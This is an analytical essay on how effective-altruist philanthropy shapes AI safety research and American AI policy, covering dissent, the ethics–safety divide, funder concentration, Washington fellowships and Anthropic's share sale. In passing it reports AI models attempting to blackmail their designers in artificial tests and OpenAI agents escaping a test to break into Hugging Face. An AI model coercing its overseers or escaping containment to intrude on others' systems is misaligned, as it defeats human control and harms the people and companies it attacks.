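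About a dozen effective altruists also wrote to Cremer privately to thank her for speaking up. One admitted to having been "too cowardly" to post in public. Another correspondent alleged actual punishment, writing that after they criticised the system "someone decided I was a troublemaker that should not be funded". The essay doesn't identify the writer or the funder, so nobody else can check this claim. People who agreed with Cremer were also the most likely to write to her.

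*It's been a rough few months, hasn't it?*, a long critique on the movement's forum, has the same problem. Its anonymous writers, who call themselves committed effective altruists, say many others agree but keep quiet to protect their careers and their chances of another grant. When someone asked for examples, the writers answered that there were bound to be few, because papers suppressed by fear never appear. That is true, but it also means that a shortage of examples isn't evidence for or against their claim.

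A survey could get around this with a list experiment. Half of the field's grantees would read four harmless statements, such as "I work from home on Fridays", and report only how many were true of them. The other half would read the same four plus "I have held back a criticism because I was worried about a funder". If the averages were 1.9 and 2.2, about 30% of grantees would have held back a criticism, and none of them would have had to admit it. With 200 people in each half, the margin of error would be around 20 percentage points, so a large share of the field would need to take part.

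Some of the testimony is about ordinary caution. One adviser to wealthy donors says he has sat in strategy meetings where organisations asked, "what will Coefficient Giving think of that?" He runs a small fund himself and could gain if donors spread their money around, but his account is plausible because most charities consider their main donor when they plan. It would do more damage if a research group asked the same question about its findings, but the adviser doesn't claim to have seen that.

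Animal advocates, whose field also depends heavily on effective-altruist money, have made similar complaints. *Against ‘Effective Altruism’*, an essay in the journal Radical Philosophy, reports that charity ratings based on the movement's ideas pushed some animal groups to change their missions to qualify for money. Advocates objected, but often quietly, for fear of alienating funders. This suggests that the fear comes from depending on a few donors and has little to do with AI, although the evidence is testimony from an opponent of the movement.

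Cremer also received a leaked draft in 2019 of a Centre for Effective Altruism system for scoring people who attended its conferences. The measure, PELTIV ("Potential Expected Long-Term Instrumental Value"), rated people on qualities such as integrity, conscientiousness and being "value-aligned", and gave points for IQ only above 120. People who worked on global poverty or climate change scored low, while those who worked on AI or for effective-altruist organisations scored highest. The person responsible told Cremer that the centre had dropped the measure. It was for conferences and recruitment, so it isn't evidence about grants. But if anybody scored people for agreeing with the movement, others could reasonably suspect that disagreement could hurt them.

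The clearest case of a donor withdrawing money partly because of people's views is Good Ventures' 2024 decision to withdraw funding from Lightcone and the rationalists, which Dustin Moskovitz explained publicly. Even there, criticism alone doesn't seem to have ruled out later support. Oliver Habryka of Lightcone attacked the decision at length, and two years later Moskovitz appeared as a tentative donor to a grant round that Habryka launched.

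### Paying for criticism

Funders in the network have also paid people to criticise them. In June 2022 the Centre for Effective Altruism ran a contest for critiques of the movement. The FTX Future Fund offered prizes of up to $1.5 million for critical perspectives on AI. GiveWell and the Centre for Effective Altruism publish lists of their own mistakes.

Media organisations with effective-altruist money have published criticism too. When Vox ran Cremer's essay, it disclosed that Bankman-Fried's family foundation had awarded a grant to Future Perfect, a section of Vox. Transformer, whose primary funder is Coefficient Giving, published an article on the field's insularity. All this suggests that the donors either were not determined to silence critics or failed to do so.

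In February 2022 Cremer spent an hour proposing reforms to William MacAskill, one of the movement's founders. She wanted protection for whistleblowers, reporting of conflicts of interest, less dependence on effective-altruist donors and democratic control over some grants. He told her that the leadership had a range of opinions. Effective altruists later held their essay competition and left 253 comments on her paper, but she says they adopted none of her suggestions.

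The contests show that these funders will pay to hear that they are wrong about AI or about which charities are best, but not that they will give up any control when the criticism is about who should decide where the money goes. A donor who learns that deworming works less well than expected can move the money and remain in charge of it, while a donor who accepts democratic grantmaking has to give up that control.

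But donors can turn down a proposal without silencing the person who made it. They might have considered Cremer's reforms and thought that a vote would produce worse grants. They have also made changes similar to a few of her proposals. Coefficient Giving now publishes a conflict-of-interest policy, and SFF has added fairness and freedom tracks, each with its own group of evaluators. Nothing shows that either change was a response to her.

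Many effective altruists took her seriously as well. Griffes (2023) shared the essay on the movement's forum in *How effective altruists ignored risk*. One commenter found "some very legitimate concerns" in it, along with a few potshots, and hoped she wouldn't give up on talking to the community.

### Extinction risk and present harms

A different group of critics thinks the network's money has distorted the choice of problems. Researchers in "AI ethics" mostly study harms that are already happening. In *AI Safety with Shazeda Ahmed*, an episode of the philosophy podcast Overthink, Ahmed mentions hiring software trained on the CVs of white men from elite universities, and police face-recognition systems that misidentify people. People had worked on these problems for years before the "AI safety" community adopted that name.

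Timnit Gebru, who runs the Distributed AI Research Institute, objected on moral grounds. She told MIT Technology Review that she found it very strange to conclude that the best way to do good is to work on artificial general intelligence, a hypothetical AI that can match people at most tasks. She compared this to preferring a science-fiction scenario to real people, and criticized pulling billions of dollars into it "while people are starving".

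Kemp thinks such a preference might spread because a few important funders have a particular ideology and, deliberately or not, choose the ideas that appeal to them. In his account, researchers then learn to use the same language to get money and rise in the field. The New Republic suggests rich people might like these ideas in particular because a philosophy about maximising returns can make great wealth look like a step towards a better world. That may explain some donors, but it doesn't fit Tallinn very well. He is a technology investor who wants speed limits and liability laws for the technology industry, which he would be unlikely to want if he were looking for an excuse to get richer.

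The most detailed study of how this works is *Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety* (2024), by Shazeda Ahmed and her co-authors. They examine how the community maintains itself and its ideas through four kinds of activity: online forums and career advice, AI forecasting, safety research, and prize competitions. They argue that these activities reinforce each other. A student who joined a campus group, read its recommended books, took a job at an AI company, and spent her evenings reading forum posts about safety would get her moral and technical beliefs from the same people.

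The paper treats prize competitions as one way the community keeps itself going, while defenders of the movement cite them as evidence of openness. Both can be right, because a contest can reward a real objection and also get clever outsiders to spend months on the questions the funder cares about.

Ahmed told Overthink that her team began its search for people who do AI safety work with the FTX Future Fund's grants. That was a sensible way to study the influence of effective-altruist money but a poor way to measure how much of the field lies outside that influence, because the grant list left out anyone the fund hadn't supported. The team also chose not to study parallel communities such as AI ethics in depth. Their study can therefore show how one community recruits and persuades people, but not what those people or that money would have done otherwise.

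Gebru and Émile Torres go further. Torres, a philosopher, spent ten years in the movement, often working on AI safety, before becoming one of its harshest critics. *Whose Safety?* (2026) summarises Gebru and Torres's argument that the field's roots lie in a bundle of ideologies descended from eugenics, which they call TESCREAL (transhumanism, extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism). Torres told Hendrix (2024), in *Resisting AI and the Consolidation of Power*, that all the leading AI companies came out of this movement and that the profit motive explains at most half of what they do.

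Where an idea came from is weak evidence about whether it is true. Whether a method for detecting deception in AI models works doesn't depend on the views of the people who first worried about deception. *Whose Safety?* has a better objection that doesn't rely on an idea's origins. AI companies design their published safety frameworks internally, and the people their systems might harm have had no part in writing them.

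Part of the dispute is about what "safety" means. *What Is AI Safety?* (Harding and Kirk-Giannini, 2025) discusses a simple definition under which any research that aims to prevent or reduce harm from AI counts as safety research. Wrongful arrests caused by AI would then be a safety problem. The paper points out that this definition conflicts with how people and organisations in the field tend to talk. It is also broader than the definition behind the funding totals used here, which leave out work on fairness and privacy. Because those totals exclude most money for present harms by definition, they can't show that donors neglect such harms. That would require a comparison with a separate total for AI ethics.

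The technical work of AI safety and AI ethics also overlaps more than the argument suggests. *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (2025) says that effective altruism heavily influenced the direction of AI safety. It traces the field's technical agenda to a list of five problems, one of which is keeping systems reliable on data unlike their training data. A face-recognition system that does badly on people who were rare in its training data has a version of that problem. Yet researchers in the two fields seldom work together. In one co-authorship network, about 83% of links were between researchers in the same field.

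Gebru's comparison with science fiction is also out of date. She made it in October 2022, before ChatGPT came out. By late 2025, AI models had beaten human experts at some virology tasks, and some had tried to blackmail their designers in artificial tests. Neither result proves that AI could cause human extinction, but a donor no longer has to care about the distant future to think these problems are worth studying. People who care mainly about present harms may still think that work on those harms gets too little money in comparison.

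### Did the money displace anything?

Jacob Metcalf of the research institute Data & Society told Hendrix that money from these donors pulls scientists and policy experts into one ideology and hides other paths. He asked how many other views there would be if funders had let "a million flowers bloom". This is plausible, but he gave no figures for work that had lost funding as a result.

Most of the philanthropic money for AI safety probably didn't come at the expense of AI ethics. Good Ventures supplied most of it, and the other large causes it funds are global health, farm animals, science and American policy. If Moskovitz and Cari Tuna had never heard of AI risk, they would probably have funded more malaria nets. Gebru's remark about starving people therefore fits their choice better than a complaint about lost ethics grants. Even that trade-off was hard to see in 2026, when Coefficient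 Giving greatly increased its funding for both AI safety and global health.

Money for other AI concerns has also grown. Humanity AI pledged $500 million, mostly for concerns such as jobs and democracy, when AI safety funding was already rising fast. Such a large pledge would be surprising if safety donors had used up the money available for that work. But at $100 million a year, it equals less than a fifth of the $566 million that the main AI safety funders gave in 2025, and about a twentieth of what they expect to give in 2026. So safety funding mostly did not displace money for other concerns, but it still left the two fields with very unequal funding.

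Displacement is more likely where the network's funding influences how others spend their money. Open Philanthropy supplied a quarter of the roughly $20 million in the National Science Foundation's safety programme, and the other $15 million or so could have gone to other computer science. Ahmed objects to this kind of arrangement because it spreads the community's ideas through a respected public institution. A supporter would accept the same facts but disagree with Ahmed about whether the research was worth having, saying that $5 million of charity persuaded the government to spend three times as much on a neglected problem.

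Funding can also displace research by drawing people away from it. Ahmed told Hendrix that the FTX Future Fund sometimes paid for professors to take a semester off teaching to do research. Some thought of it as an ordinary grant and never asked what the donor believed. If a professor used the time for safety research when she would otherwise have studied bias in hiring software, AI ethics lost research even though no ethics funder had cut a grant, but it lost nothing if she would otherwise have taught an introductory course.

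Training programmes turn away many applicants, and what those people do next could help to settle this. If a large share of those who narrowly miss a place go on to work in AI ethics, the programmes are probably drawing people away from it. If most go to technology companies or finance, the programmes aren't doing so.

Critics of the industry have trouble publishing their work, but effective-altruist donors don't seem to be the main reason. Metcalf and Jenna Burrell, also of Data & Society, edited the journal issue that included Ahmed's study. They had collected papers about power in AI that had been hard to publish. Metcalf said earlier reviewers had complained that the papers were too negative or generalised too much about people. Those reviewers came from computer science and neighbouring fields, so more AI safety funders would not have helped.

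### The case for one large funder

A single funder can build expertise that several small ones would struggle to match. If ten funders shared the world's estimated 30 to 60 AI safety grantmakers equally, each would have three to six, too few to have a specialist in every subject. New funders might also hire staff away from existing ones, in which case donors would pay to run more organizations while the same people made the same decisions.

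Applicants would also have more paperwork. If five funders each took up 20 hours of a group's time, as Coefficient Giving usually does, the group would spend 100 hours, or two and a half working weeks, answering many of the same questions. Funders can avoid this by sharing notes, but then they are more likely to repeat each other's mistakes.

A single funder can coordinate grants more easily than several funders can. Two funders can each give a large grant to the same group without knowing about the other's, while another group gets nothing. A single funder can also decide that the field needs one good organisation to track AI progress, and avoid paying for three mediocre ones.

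Warren Buffett is a famous example of a donor who chose to concentrate his giving. In 2006 he pledged most of it to the Gates Foundation, which already had the staff to use it, and many people praised him for putting results ahead of his ego. He has since left the foundation out of his estate plans. This shows that a fund that relies on another donor's fortune can lose it, but not that his original choice was a mistake.

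### The unilateralist's curse

One argument for having few funders is the unilateralist's curse. When several well-meaning people can each take an action alone, it happens as soon as one of them thinks it would do good. Their estimates are imperfect, and the person who acts is usually the most optimistic, whose estimate is often too high. The more people there are, the more likely it is that one of them gets it badly wrong.

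In AI safety, the harmful action might be a grant for research that mostly helps companies build more dangerous systems. Suppose each funder has a 5% chance of mistakenly approving such a grant. If the funders decide independently, the chance that at least one approves it is about 10% with two funders (1 − 0.95²) and about 54% with fifteen (1 − 0.95¹⁵).

Extra funders help good projects by the same arithmetic. The table also uses the earlier assumption that each funder wrongly rejects 30% of good projects. All the percentages are made up to show how the argument works.

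| Funders | Chance that nobody funds a good project | Chance that somebody funds a harmful project |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30% | 5% |
| 2 | 9% | 10% |
| 5 | 0.2% | 23% |
| 15 | almost 0% | 54% |
| 5, but two must agree | 3% | 2% |

If 100 good projects and 100 harmful ones seek funding, going from one funder to two gets 21 more good projects funded and about 5 more harmful ones. That is worth it unless a harmful project does more than about four times as much harm as a good one does good. Going from two funders to five adds only about 9 good projects and about 13 harmful ones. On these numbers, the best arrangement might well be two or three independent funders.

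The adviser who described the strategy meetings wants more large funders. His reply to this objection is that there would probably be fewer than fifteen, since there isn't enough money for a hundred, and that funders who consult each other are hardly acting alone. He thinks the greater danger is a lone funder with no peer to talk it out of a mistake.

His point about numbers is weak. The curse can arise with fewer than a hundred funders, and in the example a harmful project has a better than even chance of being funded when there are fifteen. If a harmful project could do much more damage than a good one could prevent, even five funders might be too many.

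Sharing assessments works much better, as the last row of the table shows. If five funders agree that at least two of them must approve a project, they fund fewer harmful projects than a single funder does and miss fewer good ones. But the rule would block every project that only one funder likes. The AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund might not have made some of its early technical grants if it had needed Coefficient Giving's approval. Funders could avoid this by requiring a second approval only when somebody has warned that a project might be dangerous.

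Another funder can pay for a project that Open Philanthropy rejects, but it can stop a grant that Open Philanthropy wants to make only by persuading Open Philanthropy's staff. Open Philanthropy was by far the field's largest regular funder when it gave OpenAI $30 million in 2017, and some safety researchers now think that OpenAI has made the world more dangerous. If they are right, the grant was harmful, but having several major funders wouldn't have prevented it as long as each could act alone.

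## Has the funding bought political influence?

The EA network has funded people and research that shaped American AI policy, so in that sense its money has bought influence. There is no public evidence that donors told those people what to recommend or planned the 2026 campaign to slow AI down.

### What the law allows

Charitable money can pay for research that officials read, fellows who work in government offices, public advocacy, and lobbying, which means asking legislators to support or oppose a bill.

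American donors can deduct gifts to a 501(c)(3) charity from their taxable income. In return, the charity must stay out of election campaigns, and lobbying can't be a "substantial part" of its activities. The House Oversight Committee's *Comer Continues to Investigate Violations of Political Lobbying Restrictions* cites the lobbying limit against an unrelated group. Because "substantial" is vague, many charities choose an alternative rule that sets dollar limits. Under that rule, a charity that spends $2 million a year can spend up to $250,000 of it on lobbying, and no charity can spend more than $1 million.

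A 501(c)(4) advocacy group can lobby without limit for its cause. It can also spend money on elections, as long as that isn't its main activity. Donations to it are not tax-deductible.

The limit on lobbying by charities covers only legislation. A think tank that advises the White House on an executive order, or an agency on export rules, isn't lobbying for tax purposes. Much of the influence critics complain about took this form, so the groups involved could have obeyed the law and still changed policy a great deal.

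### Fellows in Washington

In October 2023 Politico reported that Open Philanthropy, now Coefficient Giving, was paying for more than a dozen AI fellows in Congress, federal agencies and think tanks. Lazzaro (2023) summarised the findings for Fortune in *The truth about how the AI sausage is being made in Washington*. The three senators helping Chuck Schumer, then the Senate majority leader, with AI legislation each had a fellow working on AI or a related area. A fourth senator's fellow had come directly from OpenAI.

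The Horizon Institute for Public Service runs the best-known programme of this kind, which places people with technical knowledge in government. According to the Washington Examiner's *Effective Altruism-linked nonprofit placed fellows in key government offices, secured influence*, Open Philanthropy gave Horizon its first $2.9 million, and Good Ventures gave it $11.8 million in 2023. Both sums probably came from the same fortune.

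Horizon has placed nine fellows with Republicans in Congress and six with Democrats. Others went to the Defense and Commerce departments, the White House, and think tanks including the conservative Heritage Foundation. At least two worked on export controls for advanced chips, which many effective altruists support. Senator Jim Banks, a Republican, hosted a fellow and later introduced a bill to give American buyers priority over foreign ones for the best chips. His office didn't answer when the Washington Examiner asked whether the fellow had helped with it. Even if the fellow did help, Banks may have wanted a fellow because he was already worried about China.

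Horizon says that it takes no policy positions, doesn't screen applicants for ideology, and lets hosts direct the fellows' work. Some fellows have published essays criticising apocalyptic arguments about AI, which Horizon would presumably have tried to avoid if the programme were meant to place people who believe those arguments.

Tim Stretton of the Project on Government Oversight, a watchdog group, still calls the arrangement a conflict of interest because fellows work on policies their funder cares about. He isn't quite right to describe the fellows as the AI industry's people, but Dustin Moskovitz did still own his stake in Anthropic in 2023.

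Researchers could test whether fellows change policy by comparing offices that asked for a fellow and got one with similar offices that asked and didn't, though nobody seems to have done this. If the offices with fellows went on to sponsor many more bills about catastrophic risk, the programme probably had an effect.

### Georgetown, RAND and the Biden White House

The links to the Biden administration's AI policy are better documented. Open Philanthropy gave Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology $97 million between 2019 and 2021, nearly all of the centre's funding. The centre's founder, Jason Matheny, worked in the White House from March 2021 to June 2022. According to records in the Washington Examiner's *Documents show how a tech-connected nonprofit shaped Biden-era AI policy* (2026), he brought in Ben Buchanan from the centre. Buchanan became one of the main architects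 of the limits on selling advanced chips to China, which Anthropic later urged the Trump administration to keep.

Matheny hired Buchanan under the Intergovernmental Personnel Act of 1970, which lets a university or non-profit lend an employee to the government. Georgetown kept paying his salary and the government reimbursed the university every month, so taxpayers, not Moskovitz, paid for his work in the White House. Buchanan says that he followed every ethics rule and answered only to the president and senior staff.

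The Washington Examiner itself cautions that donors often support people who already agree with them, and that may well be what happened here. The funding still gives rich donors extra influence, because they help decide which experts with sincere opinions can make a career in Washington.

Matheny went on to run RAND. In December 2023 Politico reported that RAND researchers had strongly influenced President Biden's executive order on AI, and that RAND had received more than $15 million from Open Philanthropy that year. VentureBeat asked Sella Nevo, who directed a RAND centre that had Open Philanthropy funding, about this in *The widening web of effective altruism in AI security*. He replied that his centre had no direct part in the order, and that the order's rules on protecting model weights were already in voluntary commitments the White House had announced months before his team's report.

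Nevo could speak only for his own centre. Matheny, RAND's chief executive, had told an internal meeting that RAND's work "informed" new export controls and a forthcoming executive action, so by his account RAND did have influence. As Nevo pointed out, RAND has advised policymakers for decades, and a think tank that spends $15 million can be expected to have some readers in government.

Matheny's seat on Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which he held until the end of 2023, was a clearer conflict than his funding. The trust can choose some of the company's directors. Its trustees have no financial stake in Anthropic, but it's awkward for someone to help oversee one AI company while his think tank advises the government on rules for all of them.

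Critics also disagree about what the influence achieved. Jacobin's *Effective Altruists Are Stoking Tensions With China* (2024) accused effective-altruist think tanks of pushing a hawkish agenda on China. By 2026 the Trump administration was arguing that the movement's ideas about AI safety would make America fall behind China.

### Has anyone investigated the funders?

The clearest official inquiry into an EA-network funder began in July 2024. Ted Cruz, then the top Republican on the Senate Commerce Committee, wrote to the Commerce Department, the Transportation Department, the National Science Foundation and the Federal Trade Commission to ask about AI staff they had borrowed under the 1970 act. The committee's *Sen. Cruz Opens Investigation into Big Tech Funding Salaries of Biden Admin* names Moskovitz and Eric Schmidt as billionaires whose money paid for such staff.

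Axios' *Scoop* (2024) said this could grow into a long investigation if Republicans won the Senate. They did, but Cruz doesn't seem to have published any findings. He had a point about transparency, because the Government Accountability Office had told Congress in 2022 that the federal personnel office didn't have complete data on the programme and couldn't say how often agencies used it.

The inquiries politicians asked for in 2026 mostly targeted groups other than effective-altruist funders. RedState's *Congress Follows the Money Behind Anti-Data Center Push* (2026) describes a request by two House chairmen to investigate China-linked groups that oppose data centres. The Office of Rep. Lance Gooden's *Gooden Calls for DOJ Probe into Foreign Influence of U.S. AI Policy* is also about China, and neither piece mentions an effective-altruist funder.

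California sued OpenAI in November, and Arizona opened a criminal investigation into OpenAI and other firms (Thomas, *Arizona investigating OpenAI, other firms over possible rogue agents*).

Tax enforcement could become a bigger threat to the funders. In September, senators wrote to the Treasury about reports that officials were reviewing the tax-exempt status of left-leaning groups, including the Open Society Foundations. The letter, posted by the Senate Finance Committee (2026), says it is a crime for senior officials to ask the Internal Revenue Service to audit a particular taxpayer. That law would also protect Good Ventures.

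In 2025, during its court fight with Elon Musk, OpenAI subpoenaed several of its non-profit critics, including the advocacy group Encode and a small watchdog called the Midas Project, for information about their funding and any links to Musk. Encode had supported part of Musk's case in court, so OpenAI had some reason to ask, but Encode's general counsel, Nathan Calvin, said OpenAI also used the subpoena to ask about the group's work on a California AI safety bill. Both groups said that Musk didn't fund them.

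Musk does have an indirect financial link to Encode, because he was an early donor to the Future of Life Institute, which has funded Encode. But nobody has shown that he had any say over the institute's grants to Encode, and following money through enough organisations can connect almost any two people in this field.

### The attacks of September 2026

Effective altruism became a national political target after Anthropic's Dario Amodei called on 12 September for AI companies to slow down. President Trump dismissed fears about AI as a hoax. The Defense Department posted "Americanism, not effective altruism" on X, and Emil Michael, one of its under secretaries, told Fox News that the push for AI safety came from a "pretty dystopian" ideology. *Behind the Trump administration's pro-AI meme campaign* (Gold, 2026) describes an effort to cast effective altruists as the enemy.

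A memo then began circulating in the White House. Curi and Caputo attribute it to an unnamed political adviser to Trump who doesn't work there, though news reports have called it a White House memo. It accuses the movement of putting foreigners before citizens and "shrimp over families", and of building an "AI-doom pipeline". Its title is roughly "Effective Altruism: Opposition Research File", according to *La guerra equivocada de Trump contra el altruismo eficaz* by the philosopher Peter Singer, whose ideas helped to inspire effective altruism. People write opposition research to damage an opponent, so the memo is a poor guide to what the movement's money has done.

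David Sacks, a venture capitalist who advises Trump, says that groups linked to effective altruism belong to a "Doomer Industrial Complex" that pushes for regulation, according to *This obscure philosophy has become Trump's new AI bogeyman* (Scribner, 2026). Some of this is true. Many of these groups share funders, several want tougher rules, and their staff would find it harder to raise money if everyone stopped worrying about AI. But Sacks isn't disinterested either, since venture capitalists may gain or lose money depending on how governments regulate AI.

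The administration had other reasons to be angry with Anthropic. Singer notes that in February the company had refused to drop its restrictions on using its models for mass surveillance of Americans and for weapons that fire without human involvement. Forlini writes in *How ‘Effective Altruism’ went from fringe philosophy to Trump's AI villain* (2026) that opponents of regulation attack effective altruism to discredit wider worries about AI before those worries lead to laws.

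Many people outside effective altruism share those worries. Singer cites an Ipsos poll from March in which 66% of American adults agreed that AI development should slow down. Forlini cites a Politico poll in which 63% saw at least a moderate risk that AI would destroy humanity. Singer defends the movement but says he has often criticised effective altruists for paying too much attention to extinction.

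The polls don't prove that the funding had no effect on public opinion. The network pays for journalism, polling and advocacy, and some of its supporters are proud that it changed people's minds. Nadav Brandes, a genetics researcher at the movement's New York conference, told AFP (in a report carried by Khaleej Times) that nobody would take the issue very seriously today without "those pioneers". Defenders who credit the movement with alerting the world can't easily also claim that the world would have worried just as much without it.

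Scientists' views are harder to explain by grants. In 2023 Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the most famous AI researchers, signed a one-sentence statement about the risk of extinction from AI. The Center for AI Safety, which Open Philanthropy funds, organised the statement. The money paid for collecting the signatures, but it would be hard to argue that Hinton signed because he needed a grant.

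### Testing the Stanford Review's links

The Stanford Review, a conservative student newspaper, made the most detailed accusation in October 2026, alleging a "premeditated effort" by effective altruists to win support for a government-mandated slowdown. Its account begins in July, when OpenAI's agents escaped a test and broke into the AI company Hugging Face, and ends with Amodei's essay in September.

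The table separates grants, jobs and donations, which documents can confirm, from looser ties.

| Link in the story | Grants, jobs and donations | Looser ties |
|---|---|---|
| Two congressmen who introduced AI bills | Campaign donations linked to Anthropic | None |
| Guidelight, which supported an open letter by AI company staff | Page Hedley's former job at Longview Philanthropy | Hedley's forum account and a conference talk in 2016 |
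| Encode, which supported the same letter | Money from SFF and the Future of Life Institute | None |
| METR, which investigated the attack | SFF grants; Ajeya Cotra's former job at Coefficient Giving | Beth Barnes's forum account and student society; Cotra's marriage |
| Redwood Research, which investigated with METR | Over $70 million from Coefficient Giving | Forum accounts; whom its chief executive once dated |
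| Jacob Coxon, who resigned from Anthropic | None from a funder | Fast reposts by people at groups with SFF money |

Contributions to two congressmen are weak evidence that AI safety philanthropy has bought political influence. Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Jay Obernolte, a Republican, introduced bills on 23 July, and Anthropic ranks high on both men's lists of contributors. Companies can't legally give to federal candidates, so this money must have come from Anthropic's employees or its political action committee, not from philanthropy. Obernolte's bill was also an amended version of an earlier one, so the attack on Hugging Face can't have been the only reason for it.

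The link to Guidelight is real but weak. The Stanford Review notes that Longview got $17.9 million from the FTX Future Fund, but that fund collapsed more than a year before Hedley joined Longview. The article also claims a connection between his co-founder, Steven Adler, and the network through Jason Crawford, because Adler worked at Crawford's institute. But Crawford is best known for promoting faster technological progress, so a tie to him is weak evidence of a plot to slow it down. Adler's years as a safety researcher at OpenAI, which the article doesn't mention, explain his interest in the subject much better.

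Encode's funding is relevant to whether donors have bought political influence, and the reporters found it because Encode discloses its supporters. But Jaan Tallinn was one of five co-founders of the Future of Life Institute and doesn't run it, so the reporters are wrong to say he founded and leads it.

The funding tie is clearest at Redwood, which depends heavily on Coefficient Giving, and readers of its report with METR should know that. But the two groups were investigating OpenAI's agents, and OpenAI published its own report on the attack the same day. If Redwood and METR had exaggerated, OpenAI had the records to correct them and a strong motive to do so.

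The article's best evidence of coordination is how Coxon's resignation was publicized. The Wall Street Journal published an interview with him 18 minutes before he announced his resignation on X. His account was less than a week old and had no followers, yet three accounts reposted the announcement within 15 minutes. Two of them belonged to Calvin of Encode and Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project.

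Coxon must have spoken to the Journal in advance, and some of the people who reposted him probably knew what was coming. So somebody planned the publicity for his resignation, which is common when a whistleblower wants attention. That doesn't show that a funder asked him to resign or paid for the publicity. He also accused Anthropic by name of gambling with people's lives, which would be strange for Anthropic's friends to arrange just before its chief executive published a major essay.

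The last evidence offered for a plot is that Sam Altman, Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis endorsed Amodei's essay within hours. The timing of their posts is far too weak as evidence to show a plot that included both Musk and Altman, who had been fighting each other in court.

### Shared funding or coordination?

Groups with the same funder often look coordinated even if nobody is giving instructions. The funder picked them because it liked their views, their staff know each other, and they react to the same news. If OpenAI's agents attack another company, a dozen AI safety groups will publish something about it that week.

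Personal ties prove even less in a small field. Suppose 80% of experienced AI safety people have an account on the effective-altruist forum or have been to one of its conferences. If a reporter picked five of them at random, the chance that all five had such a tie would be 33% (0.8⁵). The 80% is invented, but the real share may be high. Nevo told VentureBeat that until recently effective altruists were one of the main groups working on AI safety and security, so anyone who had been in the field for long had probably met some.

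Evidence of coordination would be more specific, such as a message from a grantmaker suggesting when to publish, a grant agreement that required support for a bill, or drafts shared between supposedly independent groups. At least some of it would have to predate the July attack to support the charge of premeditation. The Stanford Review offers no such evidence, and it concedes that the proposals "could very well" reduce existential risk.

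On 31 July, three days after the open letter by AI company staff, Public Citizen's *An Open Letter to Members of the United States Congress* (2026) asked for an investigation of the Hugging Face attack. The Next Web's *House Democrats want AI CEOs under oath* describes similar demands from Greg Casar, who chairs the Congressional Progressive Caucus. Neither Casar nor Public Citizen, a consumer group, has obvious ties to effective altruism. If people outside the network responded in the same way and at about the same speed, the timing is weak evidence of who was behind the groups inside it.

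### Money on the other side

The sums below pay for different things, so they give only a rough sense of scale.

| Money | Amount | Period | What it pays for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta and Microsoft | nearly $69 million | 2022 | Federal lobbying on all subjects |
| Open Philanthropy to the Georgetown centre | $97 million | 2019–2021 | Research |
| Open Philanthropy to RAND | over $15 million | 2023 | Research |
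| Good Ventures to Horizon | $11.8 million | 2023 | Mostly fellowships |
| Leading the Future | over $50 million | By April 2026 | Elections |
| Anthropic to Public First Action | $20 million | Announced February 2026 | Advocacy and elections |

The 2023 grants to RAND and Horizon add up to about $27 million. That is two-fifths of what the five companies together spent on lobbying the year before, and about twice the average company's $14 million. So Moskovitz and Cari Tuna were a major force in Washington by the standards of a single technology company.

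Both sides of the comparison have gaps. The lobbying total covers tax, competition and privacy as well as AI, so it overstates what the companies spent on AI policy. But it excludes what they gave to think tanks and trade associations, and it's several years old. Some of RAND's philanthropic funding paid for work on biological threats, and an analyst who writes a report has less direct influence on a vote than a lobbyist who can visit a senator every week.

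Leading the Future is a super PAC, a political committee that can spend unlimited sums on elections as long as it doesn't coordinate with candidates. It wants federal law to override state AI laws. The Tech Oversight Project (2026), which opposes the super PAC, says the committee had received over $50 million by April from backers including leaders of OpenAI. That is nearly twice the 2023 grants to RAND and Horizon combined, and the committee can spend it to help candidates win, which charities may not do.

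Anthropic's $20 million donation to Public First Action, a 501(c)(4) group that supports AI regulation, should be counted with Leading the Future's money in this comparison because it came from a company with a commercial interest in how governments regulate its rivals. Adding it to the philanthropic total would overstate both how political effective-altruist donors are and how charitable Anthropic's spending is. The personal ties between Anthropic and the funders are a good reason to watch both, but Coefficient Giving's grants and Anthropic's political donations follow different rules and come from different people's money.

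### Why the donor matters more in policy

If Redwood claims that a method catches an AI system misbehaving, another laboratory can rerun the test, regardless of who paid for the original. A recommendation to license AI companies is much harder to check because it depends on predictions and values as well as facts, so busy legislators judge it partly by who is behind it.

Coefficient Giving told potential donors in 2025 that money is less interchangeable in policy than in, say, delivering health services, because a group's funders affect how others see it. It said a right-of-centre group benefits from recognisably right-of-centre donors, and a group working on European policy benefits from European donors. This is one reason it usually advises AI policy donors on their own giving instead of pooling their money.

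Moskovitz, for example, promised $20 million in 2016 to help defeat Donald Trump. A conservative group that wants to persuade Trump's officials to test AI models for dangerous abilities would be foolish to list him as its top donor, however good its research is. A million dollars from a Republican businessman could help that group more than $5 million from Moskovitz's foundation, Good Ventures.

But the new donors have to be actually independent. If Coefficient Giving finds a conservative donor, recommends the group and does all the vetting, the group will have a conservative name on its website, but the same people will still be behind the decision. If a reporter discovered the arrangement, it would make a much stronger story than a list of forum accounts. The group could avoid this by publicly disclosing who advised the donor, but it would then lose some of the political benefit.

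## Will fortunes from AI companies spread the funding or concentrate it further?

Fortunes from AI companies could spread the funding or concentrate it further, depending on who gives the money away. If the new donors mostly go through Coefficient Giving, its share of AI safety philanthropy could rise from just over half to about two-thirds. If they set up several institutions of their own, its share could fall to about a quarter. Either way, more of the field's income would depend on the share prices of companies it is supposed to watch.

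### What Anthropic's listing made available

Anthropic sold shares to the public for the first time on 18 November 2026, at $83 each. That price valued the company at about $1.5 trillion, counting shares it has promised but not yet issued. Trading opened at $111.50 the next day, and the price had dropped to $87.64 by 23 November, according to *'Voluntary, revocable'* (Canelakes, 2026).

Hardly any of this wealth can reach a charity yet. According to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026), employees could sell up to 10% of their holdings from the first day of trading, but most must keep the rest for up to 180 days, until mid-May 2027. The seven co-founders may have to wait until November 2027 to sell freely. Both periods can end sooner, after Anthropic reports certain quarterly results.

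| Source | Shares (millions) | Value at $87.64 | Who chooses the recipients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Co-founders' pledges | 1,352 | $118 billion | Each founder |
| Anthropic Public Benefit Fund | 847 | $74 billion | Anthropic |
| Employees' pledges | about 242 | $21 billion | Employees |
| Anthropic's match on those pledges | about 558 | $49 billion | Presumably employees |

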